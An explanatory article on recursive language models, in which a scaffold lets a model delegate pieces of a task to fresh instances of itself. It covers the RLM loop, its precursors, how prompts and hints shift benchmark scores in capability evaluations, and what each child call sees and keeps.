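# Language models that call fresh copies of themselves: how recursive self-calls work and what they change for capability evaluation

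## What does it mean for a language model to call a fresh copy of itself?

A language model can hand part of a task to another instance of itself if the program around it allows this. The model writes a request, and the program starts a new instance with that request as its prompt and returns the answer as text. Researchers call this recursive because the new instance may also be able to delegate. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes the best-studied version, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), which keeps the user's prompt outside the model and lets the model write code that calls the model on pieces of the prompt. So far, RLMs have mainly been used on inputs too long for a model to read well in one go. They raise scores a great deal on some tests, which matters when judging a model's capabilities from its test scores.

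### What happens in one call

A call to a language model takes in text and returns text, like a mathematical function. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, write it as *f*: Σ\* → Σ\*, where Σ\* is the set of all sequences of tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages. During a call, the model produces one token, the program appends it to the text so far, and this repeats until a stopping condition is met.

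After a call ends, the model keeps nothing from it. A chatbot seems to remember the conversation only because the program resends the whole history with every new message. Anthropic's developer documentation describes this process, in which each reply becomes part of the next input.

A fresh copy is a second call to the same model with a different prompt, one that leaves out the history of the first call. The word "copy" is slightly misleading, since nobody duplicates anything. *Recursive Language Models* (2026), a report from Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, uses the phrase "fresh instances of itself". "Itself" can also be inexact, because the second call sometimes goes to a different model. In their main GPT-5 experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the user's task to GPT-5 and the delegated pieces to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

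The scaffold (some authors say harness) is the ordinary program that builds the prompts, runs the model's code and determines when to call the model again. The root call is the instance that receives the user's task and produces the final answer. A child call is any new instance that starts during the run, and its only input is the text the scaffold passes to it.

Recursive self-calls are different from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors. Even a thousand self-calls leave a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. Developers can separately train a model to delegate better, but self-calls work without that training.

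### Why not read everything at once?

Every model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can handle in one call. Instructions, earlier messages, documents, tool results and the reply all count towards it. GPT-5, the model used in many of the RLM experiments, has a window of 272,000 tokens. Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have windows of a million tokens.

A model can read a text poorly even when it fits in the context window. Quality tends to fall as the input grows, an effect called context rot. This is hard to measure because longer inputs usually come with harder questions. *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models by Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI, therefore kept the question fixed and added only irrelevant text. Its basic set-up was a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model is asked about one sentence (the needle) hidden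 in a long document. In one case the needle was a writing tip from a college classmate. Models became less reliable as the document grew, and they declined faster when the question and needle were less similar in meaning. Adding even one similar but wrong sentence, such as a writing tip from a college *professor*, lowered the scores.

Those models are old by now, but newer ones show the same effect. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and found statistically significant declines on two kinds of task: keeping track of a changing state, and learning a pattern from observations. The difficulty of the task matters as well as the length of the input. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, mostly on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Several models did well on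 the easier versions of the tasks, but scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. A claim that a model "handles a million tokens" therefore means little unless the task is specified.

### One long report, read in three ways

Suppose a safety inspectorate wants to know how many of the accidents in a 2,000-page report came from faulty wiring. The report is about 800,000 tokens long, but the model's context window holds only 200,000.

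The straightforward approach is for the scaffold to feed the report page by page into one long conversation. The context window fills up after about 500 pages. A model with a million-token window could fit the whole report, but context rot is a real concern at that length.

The second approach is compaction. When the context window fills up, the scaffold has the model write a summary, then replaces the original text with it. This is standard practice, and Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends it as the primary strategy for long conversations. Zhang and colleagues object that compaction assumes some early details can safely be dropped, which is false when the answer depends on details throughout the text. However, *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when their context is compacted frequently.

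Both can be right, depending on the question. A running tally of wiring accidents fits in one line of a summary, so compaction should handle the inspectorate's question quite well. If the inspectorate instead wanted every pair of accidents that involved the same contractor, the summary would have to list the contractor for every accident so far, and would no longer be much of a summary.

In the third approach, the scaffold stores the report as a variable in a REPL, a programming session that runs code in steps and keeps its variables between steps. Keeping a long input there instead of in the root call's prompt is called context offloading. The root call receives only the question and a note about the variable, and writes code that cuts the report into, say, 40 pieces of 50 pages. Each child call gets one piece of about 20,000 tokens and an instruction to list the wiring accidents in it.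 The code then collects the 40 short lists and counts the entries.

Yang and colleagues reduce the pattern to two operations. A *call* pauses the parent and opens a new context, the child, that holds only the subtask. A *return* adds only the child's answer to the parent's text and discards the rest of the child's work. The parent's context therefore grows by the length of the answers, no matter how much the children read to produce them.

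Because the children are isolated from each other, they can't detect when their reports overlap. If page 300 and page 1,700 describe the same accident, two children will each report it. The root call has to allow for this, perhaps by asking for dates and places so that its code can remove duplicates. A poor split can spoil the result even if every child completes its own task correctly.

### Where the idea came from

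In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI did something close to the inspectorate example. They trained a version of GPT-3 with a context window of only 2,048 tokens to summarise whole novels. A fixed rule cut the book into chunks, the model summarised each chunk, and then the same model summarised the summaries until one remained. Their larger aim was to help people supervise work too long to check directly. The summaries were sensible but often left out important details, and only about 5% of books had a summary that matched human quality.

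In that system a programmer's rule did all the splitting, but over the next few years researchers moved more of that job to the model. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used one call to break a problem into easier ones and further calls to solve them in order, with the earlier answers included in each prompt. On a toy task of joining the last letters of twelve words, this raised accuracy from 32% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 74%. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, sent each kind of subtask to its own prompt, and a prompt could call itself on a smaller input. To reverse a long list, the reversal prompt split it in half repeatedly until the pieces were short enough for the model to reverse reliably.

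*Recursion of Thought* (Lee and Kim, 2023) trained models to call themselves by producing a special token. The token opened a new context for a sub-question, and the answer then replaced the token in the original text. GPT-3 trained this way got near-perfect scores on arithmetic whose full working was far too long for its context window. But the training required worked examples that marked where each call should go, and training on 8-digit multiplication didn't carry over to 16 digits. Lee and Kim also tried plain prompting and found it too inaccurate. A problem with a thousand sub-steps needs every step to be right, and if errors are independent, even 99.9% accuracy per step gives a correct result only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

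By 2024, models were good enough to call copies of themselves when prompted. In *THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a model with a few examples in its prompt could start child threads that returned only the tokens the parent needed. *ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024) dropped the examples and let the root model decide when to use a delegation tool. Delegation sometimes failed in one of two ways. Either a model did too much of the task itself and filled its context window, or it passed the whole task to a child, which passed it to another child, and so on. By a rough count based on the shape of the logs, GPT-4o passed the whole task down this way in 45% of its runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites.

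The RLM, first described in a blog post in October 2025, added the combination of keeping the user's input outside the root model's window and making calls from inside code. In THREAD and ReDel, the input had to fit in that window, and the model had to write out each delegation in words. A model that writes a loop can start thousands of child calls with a few lines of code. Commercial coding tools with sub-agents are related systems.

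### Capability evaluations and the four test tasks

A capability evaluation tests what a model *can* do, rather than what it usually does. Developers and governments use these tests to decide, for example, what safeguards a model needs before release. To bring out the model's best performance, evaluators work on its prompts, tools and scaffold, and sometimes give it extra training. This is called elicitation. When it falls short, a low score may reflect the set-up more than the model.

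The set-up can change scores enough to reverse a ranking. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave models 830 hard research questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents to search. GPT-5 answered 55.9% correctly with a keyword search engine and 70.1% with one that matches by meaning. OpenAI's older o3 model scored 63.5% with the meaning-based engine. A comparison of GPT-5 using keyword search with o3 using the meaning-based engine would therefore rank o3 higher, even though GPT-5 scored higher when both used the meaning-based engine.

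Self-calling scaffolds can have the same problem. When Prime Intellect ran GPT-5-mini as an RLM on a set of web research questions, it did worse than the same model with ordinary tools. Once the prompt included a few lines of advice on how to split up a research question, it no longer did worse. The samples were small, with 50 runs per setting.

The experiments on RLMs repeatedly use four tasks, which Zhang and colleagues chose based on how the work they require grows with the length of the input.

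| Task | What the model has to do | Relevant material as the input grows | Input length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | Find one phrase or number in unrelated text | Constant | about 8,000 to 1 million |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Answer a question from several documents out of 1,000 | Constant, but scattered | 6 to 11 million |
| OOLONG | Label nearly every entry in a list, then count or compare the labels | Linear | 131,000 |
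| OOLONG-Pairs | Find all pairs of entries that meet a condition | Quadratic | 32,000 |

S-NIAH is the single-needle version of the haystack test. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the search engine with 1,000 documents that are certain to include the ones the answer needs. In OOLONG, the entries are short questions, and the model has to classify each one by the type of answer it asks for, such as a place or a number, before it can say which type is most common. OOLONG-Pairs is Zhang and colleagues' variant, in which the work grows with the number of pairs of entries. 1,000 entries make 499,500 pairs, and 2,000 make almost two million, so OOLONG-Pairs at 32,000 tokens can be harder than OOLONG at four times that length.

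A high OOLONG score from an RLM is weak evidence that the underlying model has become better at reading long texts. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can gather information from all over a long text, and the individual labels are easy on purpose. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues pointed out that a program could in theory get around the difficulty by calling a model on each entry separately and adding up the labels with ordinary code, which is almost exactly what an RLM can do. They kept the task anyway because real users tend to paste in a large block of text and ask about it. The benchmark's second half, built from transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, is much harder to cut into independent pieces, but Zhang and colleagues took their OOLONG questions from the first half.

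## How is the outer program started, and how does it hand work to a copy?

To its user, an RLM looks like an ordinary model: text goes in and text comes out. On their code page, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the developers of the method present it as a drop-in replacement, so a programmer changes one function call and leaves the rest of the application alone. Behind that call is a short loop, which Zhang and colleagues give as Algorithm 1. With the names changed for readability, it looks roughly like this in Python:

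```python
repl = start_repl(prompt=user_prompt)      # 1
repl.add_function(child_call)              # 2
history = [describe(repl)]                 # 3
while True:
    code = model(history)                  # 4
    output = repl.run(code)                # 5
    history += [code, shorten(output)]     # 6
    if repl.has("Final"):                  # 7
        return repl.get("Final")           # 8
```

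Line 1 starts a REPL and stores the user's whole prompt in it as a variable. No model has read anything yet. Line 2 adds a function that sends a piece of text to a new model instance and returns the reply, so code in the REPL can now make a child call with an ordinary function call.

Line 3 prepares the description that the root call reads at the start. The description contains the prompt's length, a short extract from its beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. It stays the same size whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or ten million.

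Taken literally, this means that the user's question is also stored in the variable, and the root call has to find it there. Prime Intellect's version instead puts the question directly into the root's context window and only the bulky data into the REPL. The original developers' code accepts an optional hint that only the root sees, according to its documentation, *Using the RLM Client*.

In line 4 the model reads the history and writes code, and the REPL runs that code in line 5, making any child calls it contains. The root call has already finished writing and does nothing until the code has run.

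Line 6 adds the code to the history, along with a shortened version of whatever it printed. In Prime Intellect's version the root sees 8,192 characters of output per round by default. A root call that tries to print the whole prompt gets only a fraction of it, so it has to search, cut or delegate instead. Lines 7 and 8 end the run once the code has put something in a variable called Final, and the scaffold returns the contents. (The implementation that Zhang and colleagues tested also lets the model write its answer out directly, and models sometimes mark the wrong text as final.)

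The shortening in line 6 keeps the root's context window from filling up. If the window holds *K* tokens and each round adds at most *c*, the root has room for about *K*/*c* rounds. With a window of 100,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per round, that is 50 rounds. Each round can start any number of children, so the limit on rounds does not limit how much text the children read in total.

### A similar loop that falls short

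Zhang and colleagues compare this with Algorithm 2, which can also run code, call the model on a subtask and loop. They argue that Algorithm 2 is far less powerful because of where it puts things, and they identify three flaws.

A scaffold that starts by placing the user's prompt in the root's history needs the input to fit in the root's context window, and it has to fall back on compaction when the input is too long. One comparison system in the main experiments could make child calls from inside its code, but it loaded the whole input into the root's window first, so it couldn't handle inputs of several million tokens.

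Algorithm 2 also has the model write out its final answer token by token, so the answer can't be longer than the window. This matters on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer is a list of pairs. In one run published by Zhang and colleagues, 131 users met the condition, which makes 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs. Code built the list in a few thousandths of a second, and an RLM can return it directly from the variable that holds it. The model in that run (Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba) had its list ready after the first round. It then rechecked and rebuilt the list several times before writing out its own answer instead of returning the list, and that answer was wrong.

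Zhang and colleagues consider the way Algorithm 2 starts a child call to be perhaps its most important flaw. Running code and calling a child are separate actions, so code can't call the model. Only the root can, and it has to write out each request. Many agents work the same way: the model writes a tool's name and inputs in JSON, a standard text format, and the scaffold carries out the request. An RLM instead uses programmatic child calls, in which the call is a function in the code, so the model can put it inside a loop.

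The argument is mostly about what each design makes possible. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) reports the closest experiment on whether the design matters in practice. A model was trained on short inputs in several scaffolds and then tested on longer ones. One scaffold was Pi, a coding agent that kept the input in a file and could start sub-agents. In Pi, the model learned strategies such as having sub-agents read fixed portions of the data or writing long intermediate lists by hand. These worked on short inputs but broke down on long ones. The RLM held up better because a loop written for a short list also runs on a long one.

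Pi also did fine on tasks that ordinary code can solve alone, such as following links in a graph. It fell behind the RLM when each piece of the input needed a model's judgement. The two systems also differ in other ways, including which of their calls the researchers trained, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of programmatic calls.

### Counting 10,000 questions

Suppose a user has 10,000 short questions, one per line, and wants to know how many ask for a place, a number, a person, an abbreviation, a description or something else. This is OOLONG's task with rounder numbers. At 20 tokens each, the questions total about 200,000 tokens, so a model with a 100,000-token context window can't read them all in one call. Ordinary code can't sort them either, because a keyword search can't tell what kind of question "What is the Orange Bowl?" or "What is a tonne?" is.

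The root call first prints ten lines to see the format. Then it writes something like this:

```python
from collections import Counter

questions = context.splitlines()
labels = []
for start in range(0, len(questions), 100):
    batch = questions[start:start + 100]
    reply = llm_query(instruction + "\n".join(batch))
    labels.extend(reply.splitlines())
print(len(labels), Counter(labels))
```

Here `context` is the variable that holds the input, `llm_query` is the child-call function, and `instruction` is a paragraph containing the six classes and the required output format, one label per line. The loop makes 100 child calls, one per iteration. If the instruction takes 150 tokens, each child receives 2,150 tokens, made up of the instruction and its own 100 questions. It doesn't receive the other 9,900 questions or the reason for sorting them.

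The root needs three calls, one to look at the format, one to write the loop and one to set the final answer, which brings the total to 103. With a system prompt of 2,000 tokens, the root never reads more than about 3,000 tokens at a time. It reads ten of the questions and, after the loop has run, seven numbers (the number of labels returned and the total for each class).

The first of those numbers is a useful check, because it will be 9,999 if one child skips a question. One skipped question barely affects a simple tally, but if the user also wants to know who asked what, every label after the gap will be matched to the wrong person. A careful root would check the length of each batch inside the loop. It has no similar check for wrong labels, so if a child files a place under "other", the code will include that error in the totals.

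The batch size is the root's choice, and it changes the cost a lot:

| Questions per child | Child calls | Tokens each child reads | Tokens all children read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 170 | 1,700,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 250 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,150 | 215,000 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 50,150 | 200,600 |

Very small batches waste tokens because every child has to read the instruction again. Increasing the batch size beyond 100 questions saves almost no more tokens, and a child labeling 2,500 questions in one go is again subject to context rot.

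Having to write out every child call would be a mild handicap for the root when a task needs a few dozen children, but a serious one when it needs thousands. Copying the questions into its requests would take 200,000 tokens, twice what its window holds. If the children could open a file themselves, a request might be as short as "label lines 1 to 100", perhaps 30 tokens. A hundred of those would take 3,000 tokens, which is tedious but feasible. With one question per child, the total would be 300,000 tokens, and the model would have to write 10,000 nearly identical requests without losing its place.

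In the OOLONG-Pairs run with 131 users, Qwen3-Coder had children label the 787 questions in batches of 100, which takes eight calls, and used ordinary code for all the pairing. The answer on this test grows with the square of the input, and 10,000 entries make almost 50 million pairs, but the number of labels that need a model's judgement can grow more slowly.

### The seed

The loop is the same for every task and model, but the seed varies. The seed (unrelated to the random seeds used in statistics) is everything the scaffold has before the first model call: the system prompt, variables, functions, worked examples and limits. An RLM score applies to a model with a particular seed, and changing the seed can change the score more than many model upgrades would.

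Zhang and colleagues used the same system prompt for every task, so they didn't tune it to any one benchmark. But the GPT-5 version strongly encourages the model to use child calls as much as possible. It suggests cutting the input into chunks, asking a child about each one, and having another child combine the answers. It also includes four pieces of sample code, one of which reads a Harry Potter novel section by section to find out whether Gryffindor won the House Cup.

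In tests on OOLONG that varied the examples in the prompt, even examples unrelated to the task helped. This suggests that the examples teach the model something more basic than how to solve OOLONG, most likely how to work in the REPL and call a child from code. Models in 2025 had seen plenty of Python in training, but presumably very little that calls a language model on slices of the model's own prompt.

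Other changes to the set-up can also change the examples in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues removed child calls to test the REPL alone, they also had to replace the sample code. The new samples show how to print the beginning of the input and search it for keywords. They report that this version resorted to keyword rules on tasks such as OOLONG. The model had few alternatives without child calls, but it was also following the example it had. Similarly, the prompt for deeper recursion adds a second function, which starts a child with its own REPL, and advice on when to use it. Any difference in results between depth 1 and depth 2 may therefore be partly due to the change in prompt.

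#### A warning for one model

Zhang and colleagues found that with the prompt that suited GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder tried to use a child call for everything, which led to thousands of calls on basic tasks. For Qwen3-Coder, they added a warning that child calls are expensive and that the model should put as much as it reasonably can into each one. This warning was the only difference between the two models' prompts, and it discourages child calls, whereas the rest of the prompt encourages them.

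The warning is also inconsistent. It sets a target of about 200,000 characters per call, but its example splits 1,000 lines into groups of five. Lines in the OOLONG-Pairs run are about 100 characters long, so a group of five has about 500 characters, 1/400 of the target. Qwen3-Coder seems to have stayed closer to the example. Even with the warning, its correct OOLONG runs averaged about 500 child calls, and splitting an input of some 3,000 questions into groups of five would take 600. GPT-5, which had no warning, made on the order of ten calls on a similar task.

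More calls didn't always mean more thorough work. In one OOLONG run with 3,182 questions, Qwen3-Coder made hundreds of child calls, but the counting loop that Zhang and colleagues print stops after about 1,000 questions, even though the instructions ruled out estimating. The model still got the right answer because it only had to say which of two classes was more common.

Giving every model the same seed, a prompt written with GPT-5 in mind, favours GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues list this as a problem, and they suspect the untuned prompt was part of the reason Qwen3-Coder failed to return its finished list of pairs. The prompt could instead be tuned for each model, but then the comparison would also depend on how much effort went into tuning each one.

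Advice that helps one model can hurt another. Prime Intellect's tips for web research were to split the question into smaller ones and send them to children in parallel. These tips brought GPT-5-mini back level with its score using ordinary tools. Without the tips, GLM 4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored almost twice as high as an RLM than it did with ordinary tools. With the tips, its RLM score fell to just over half of its ordinary-tools score. The call counts show that GLM 4.6 stopped making child calls when it was advised to rely heavily on them, which probably explains the drop. Each setting had only 50 runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but a swing from almost double to just over half is unlikely to be due to chance.

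#### Windows and limits

The prompt also includes an estimate of how much a child can read, which the root uses to plan its batches. For GPT-5, the estimate is about 500,000 characters, and the prompt suggests giving each child ten documents. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model with a window of 32,000 tokens, the prompt gives the limit as about 100,000 characters in one place and about 24,000 in another. The lower figure is probably a mistake, because 32,000 tokens of ordinary English come to more than 100,000 characters. A root that used the lower figure would make about four times as many calls as necessary.

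The scaffold also enforces limits. The original developers' code allows 30 rounds by default before it forces a final answer. Prime Intellect stopped any piece of code that ran for more than 120 seconds, which also limited how many child calls could fit into one loop. DSPy, a widely used library for building programs out of model calls, includes a version called *RLM* that caps the number of child calls. Every prompt in a batch counts towards the cap, and a root that exceeds it gets an error message.

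Such a cap can make a sensible plan fail. With a limit of 50 child calls for the whole run, the loop above would use them up halfway through the 10,000 questions, leaving none for a second attempt with bigger batches. The root would have to use batches of at least 200 from the start.

*DAR* (2026), a study of how well models work out what a set of rules requires, used DSPy's version of the RLM with a limit of 50 calls and 10 rounds. On a task called Airline, GPT-5.1 scored 0.863 when it answered directly and 0.125 as an RLM. On a tax law task with numerical answers, its score fell from 0.692 to 0.114. The RLM came close to the direct score only on a version with two possible answers, scoring 0.683 against 0.700, where random guessing would score about 0.5.

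GPT-5.1's score of 0.125 as an RLM comes from only one seed, and nothing in these numbers shows that the runs hit the limits. The limits may still explain the score, but the scaffold may also suit these tasks badly, or the prompt may not have suited the model. Runs with higher caps would help to tell these explanations apart.

### GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini

The clearest measurement of what a seed can do comes from LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems in mathematics, chemistry, computer science, logic and chess. The difficulty is in the length of the reasoning rather than of the input. A problem can consist of many smaller ones, with the answer to one feeding into the next, so an early slip ruins everything after it. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on it with and without the RLM scaffold, and with and without a page of hints on how to break the problems down:

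| GPT-5.2 set-up | All problems (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 38.7 | 26.0 |
| Plain model with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 |
| RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 |

Without hints, the RLM raised the overall score by 12 points, but the mathematics score fell sharply. If the five subjects carry roughly equal weight, the average for the other four must have risen from about 42% to about 62%. A reader could conclude that the scaffold helps GPT-5.2 reason or that it severely impairs the model, depending on whether they saw only the overall score or only the mathematics score.

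The hints suggest that GPT-5.2 went wrong by trying to do the mathematics itself, in code, instead of passing the sub-problems to children. They open with an instruction to the root to orchestrate and not to solve, and include a warning that models which just think harder in the REPL score about 0%. Prime Intellect saw something similar on a different set of mathematics problems. GPT-5-mini did worse as an RLM than with an ordinary Python tool, although it could do exactly the same things in both set-ups. It made almost no child calls, so the harm came from the scaffold itself rather than from delegation.

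With hints, the RLM's mathematics score recovered to 32.0%, but the plain model scored 37.0% when Zhang and colleagues gave it similar hints without the details about child calls. Although the five-point gap may be due to chance, these scores give no reason to think that self-calls helped with the mathematics. Advice on how to break a problem down helped, and the model could use it in a single call.

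Across the whole benchmark, though, the hints lowered the plain model's score by 10 points, mostly because its logic score fell from 53.6% to 19.1%. They raised the RLM's score by 15 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that without something like a REPL to keep the sub-tasks apart, the plain model got confused on the more programmatic problems. So the 65.6% depended on both the hints and the scaffold.

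### When a hint does part of the work

Every seed contains some help. It has to include details the model can't guess, such as the name of the `llm_query` function and where to put its answer, and nobody would consider that cheating. A prompt that contained the answers would make the test worthless. The LongCoT-mini hints fall somewhere between these extremes.

The instructions tell the root to have a child list the sub-questions and which of them depend on which. The root should then send out, in one batch, every sub-question whose prerequisites already have answers, and repeat this until all are answered. It should check each answer before using it, for example by asking a second child, and assemble the final answer from the stored results. If the sub-questions depend on each other in a circle, it should guess one value, work out the rest, and check whether they are consistent with the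 guess. The instructions also list warning signs, such as having made fewer than three calls to children after more than two rounds.

The hints describe how this benchmark's problems are built, including the circular ones, and the remark about scoring 0% reads as if the writer had watched earlier attempts fail. They don't answer any particular problem, so GPT-5.2 still had to find the sub-questions and solve them. But LongCoT-mini is hard largely because the model has to keep a long chain of dependent steps in order, and the hints supply a procedure for doing that. The 65.6% therefore measures how well GPT-5.2 carries out someone else's plan. The 50.6% is closer to its performance when it plans for itself, although even there the system prompt favours delegation.

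A reasonable test is whether the hint would make sense, word for word, on a task its author had never seen. The Harry Potter example passes, and so does a warning that child calls are expensive. Instructions for handling circular dependencies between sub-questions mostly fail. Prime Intellect's tips for OOLONG are borderline. They describe splitting the text into chunks, attaching the same request to each, sending them all at once and combining the results. This applies to many long inputs, but it is also nearly the full method for solving OOLONG. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with these tips than without them, so supplying most of a solution doesn't guarantee a better score.

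How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A safety evaluator who wants to know what a determined user could get GPT-5.2 to do should count the 65.6%, because such a user could write or copy the same page of hints. But the score doesn't show whether the model can find a good way to divide up an unfamiliar problem by itself, because the hints supplied one.

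## What does each copy see, and what survives the call?

The seed sets what the root call starts with. For each child call, the scaffold determines what text the child receives, what it can change while it runs, and what remains after it returns. These choices make up the per-call state.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the first of these choices with a function, Π. Let *x* be the complete record of a run so far, including everything the root and its children have written. The model reads only Π(*x*), the part of the record that Π selects. In a basic recursive model, Π selects only the text of the current call. Compaction uses a different Π. Two scaffolds can therefore show the same model different text at every step of the same task.

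### What the child receives

In the basic version that Yang and colleagues define, the child receives only the sub-question. This works when the sub-question is self-contained, as in the loop that labels questions in batches of 100, but not for the logic puzzles on which they trained a model. In those puzzles, the model must decide whether a set of conditions can all be true together. It guesses one fact, has a child work out the rest, and tries the opposite guess if the child fails. The child can't check the guess without the conditions, so Yang and colleagues put the original problem in front of every sub-question, which they call prompt prefixing.

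Prefixing the original prompt to each child call adds few tokens when the prompt is short. A 50-token question adds 5,000 tokens across 100 calls. But an RLM's original prompt may be millions of tokens long, so only the user's question can go in front, and someone has to separate it from the data first.

A fork gives the child a copy of the parent's whole history. A code example in *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) shows that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can start a child from a snapshot of the parent's history. In *Quine* (2026), a system that runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes, each child has its own task but inherits the parent's history. A fork in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also inherits the parent's system prompt, tools and model, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

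Forking saves the parent from having to explain the task, but the child's context window is partly full from the start. If the parent has 60,000 tokens of history, 40 forks start with a combined 2.4 million tokens before reading anything new. The scaffold can reuse stored computation for the shared history, which reduces the computation needed but doesn't free any space in each child's window.

Ordinary sub-agents in Claude Code get only part of Claude's context. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that they don't receive the conversation or the files Claude has already read, but they do receive a task message that Claude writes and, in most cases, the project's standing instructions. Two built-in sub-agents, Explore and Plan, skip those instructions to save time and money, so any rule they need, such as "ignore the `vendor/` directory", has to be repeated in the request.

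According to the handbook, "Fresh is not the same as independent". Two fresh sub-agents that load the same instruction file will share any mistake in it. Setting names can also mislead. A Claude Code skill with the setting `context: fork` runs in a sub-agent, not in a fork of the conversation. The safest way to find out what a child received is to log its input.

Some scaffolds let the programmer specify in code what a child call sees. In *LACUNA* (2026), a programmer can wrap the call in a function, and the child then sees the function's arguments and the program's top-level definitions, but none of the caller's local variables. *LCM* (2026) instead requires a sub-agent to state which part of the work it is handing over and which part it is keeping before it delegates. This is meant to stop sub-agents from passing on their whole task, as Zhu and colleagues saw them do in ReDel.

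### What the parent keeps

In the basic recursive model, the request disappears from the parent's text when the child starts, and the child returns only the answer. The parent's text may then contain "No" without the question it answers. For the logic puzzles, Yang and colleagues also kept the sub-question in the parent's text, followed by "The answer is" and the result. They call this question preservation.

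The table shows the options, where *p* is the original problem, *h* the parent's text before the request, *q* the sub-question and *a* the answer:

| Design | Child starts with | Parent has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | *q* | *h*, *a* |
| Prompt prefixing | *p*, *q* | *h*, *a* |
| Question preservation | *q* | *h*, *q*, *a* |
| Both, as in the logic puzzles | *p*, *q* | *h*, *q*, *a* |

Yang and colleagues' main theorem about what recursion can compute holds for both variants, but in practice the choice of variant can determine whether a given model gets the answer right.

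In an RLM, the answers go into variables, where code can store and combine them as Python values, according to DSPy. The root's history contains the code that generates the requests, but not their full text. To see the 37th child's request, the root would have to rebuild that batch and print it. In the loop for the 10,000 questions, each pass also overwrites `reply`, so only the labels remain. If a child answered in an odd format, its original reply is gone by the time the root detects a wrong count.

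### Children that disappear and children that stay

In the original developers' library, `llm_query` starts a child with no tools, while `rlm_query` starts a child that has its own REPL and can write code and make further calls. LangChain's *Deep Agents* suggests the name "recursive agents" for children that have their own tools and context.

What a child can do may also depend on its depth in the call tree. In Hugging Face's *REPL Environment for OpenEnv*, another implementation, `rlm_query` falls back to a plain model call at the maximum depth, so the same line of code starts a weaker child there. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models, gives each child half as many rounds as its parent and lets developers choose whether children inherit the parent's tools and memory.

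The developers' library, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, also lets a programmer give children different tools from the root's, so that only the root can change a database, for example. By default, the library starts afresh with every user prompt. With the option `persistent=True`, the root's REPL stays open between prompts, and the library stores the prompts as `context_0`, `context_1` and so on, and past exchanges as `history_0`, `history_1` and so on. After a plain child returns, nothing of it remains except what the code saved.

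Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent*, a coding agent released in August 2026, also keeps the children. Alex Zhang, first author of the RLM paper, helped develop it. A call to `rlm("sub-task")` starts a full session with its own REPL, directory and history. The call immediately returns a handle for the child instead of an answer, so the parent can keep working, and the child sends its findings later as a message. The parent can also send the child new instructions while it is working or after it has finished. The scaffold can remove a child from memory after 30 minutes of inactivity, and reloads it from disk when it next receives a message. Agents can message only their parent, siblings and children.

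The scaffold still has to resend the child's stored history with each follow-up, but the parent doesn't have to explain the task again, and variables the child computed are still in its REPL. However, an early misreading also stays in the history. *Quine* instead lets an agent restart itself on the same task with an empty context window, keeping only what it has saved in environment variables or files.

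### One sub-task in three designs

The safety inspectorate's report shows how these choices can go wrong. Suppose the user asks how many accidents came from faulty wiring, and adds that accidents in which nobody was hurt don't count. Each entry in the report has a description and a one-letter cause code. One child handles pages 301 to 350, which contain nine wiring accidents. People were hurt in five of them, so the correct answer for those pages is five.

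In the first design, the child gets only its pages and the request "List the accidents caused by faulty wiring", and it returns nine accidents. The child followed the request and nine is a plausible number, so nothing in the result prompts the root to check it. But the request left out a condition from the user's question, which was in the root's context window. Putting that question before the request would have fixed this and added only a few dozen tokens per child.

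A fork would have had the condition, because it inherits the conversation. But suppose the root skimmed the first few pages and concluded that code W means wiring, when W means water damage and E means wiring. The fork inherits this conclusion and lists the accidents coded W, and the other 39 forks make the same mistake. A fresh child would have had to rely on the descriptions, and would probably have got it right. If the root notices the error later, its correction doesn't automatically reach the forks already running, because each started from a snapshot of the conversation.

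In the third design, the children start fresh with the user's question at the top of their prompts, and they share a file in which the root has correctly noted that E means wiring. But the inspectorate changed its codes in 2015, and from page 1,200 onwards wiring is K. The child that reads those pages notices the change and updates the file. The child with pages 301 to 350 returns five if it opens the file before the update, but if it opens the file afterwards, it searches for K and returns zero. The same test can therefore succeed on one run and fail on another, depending on which child is faster.

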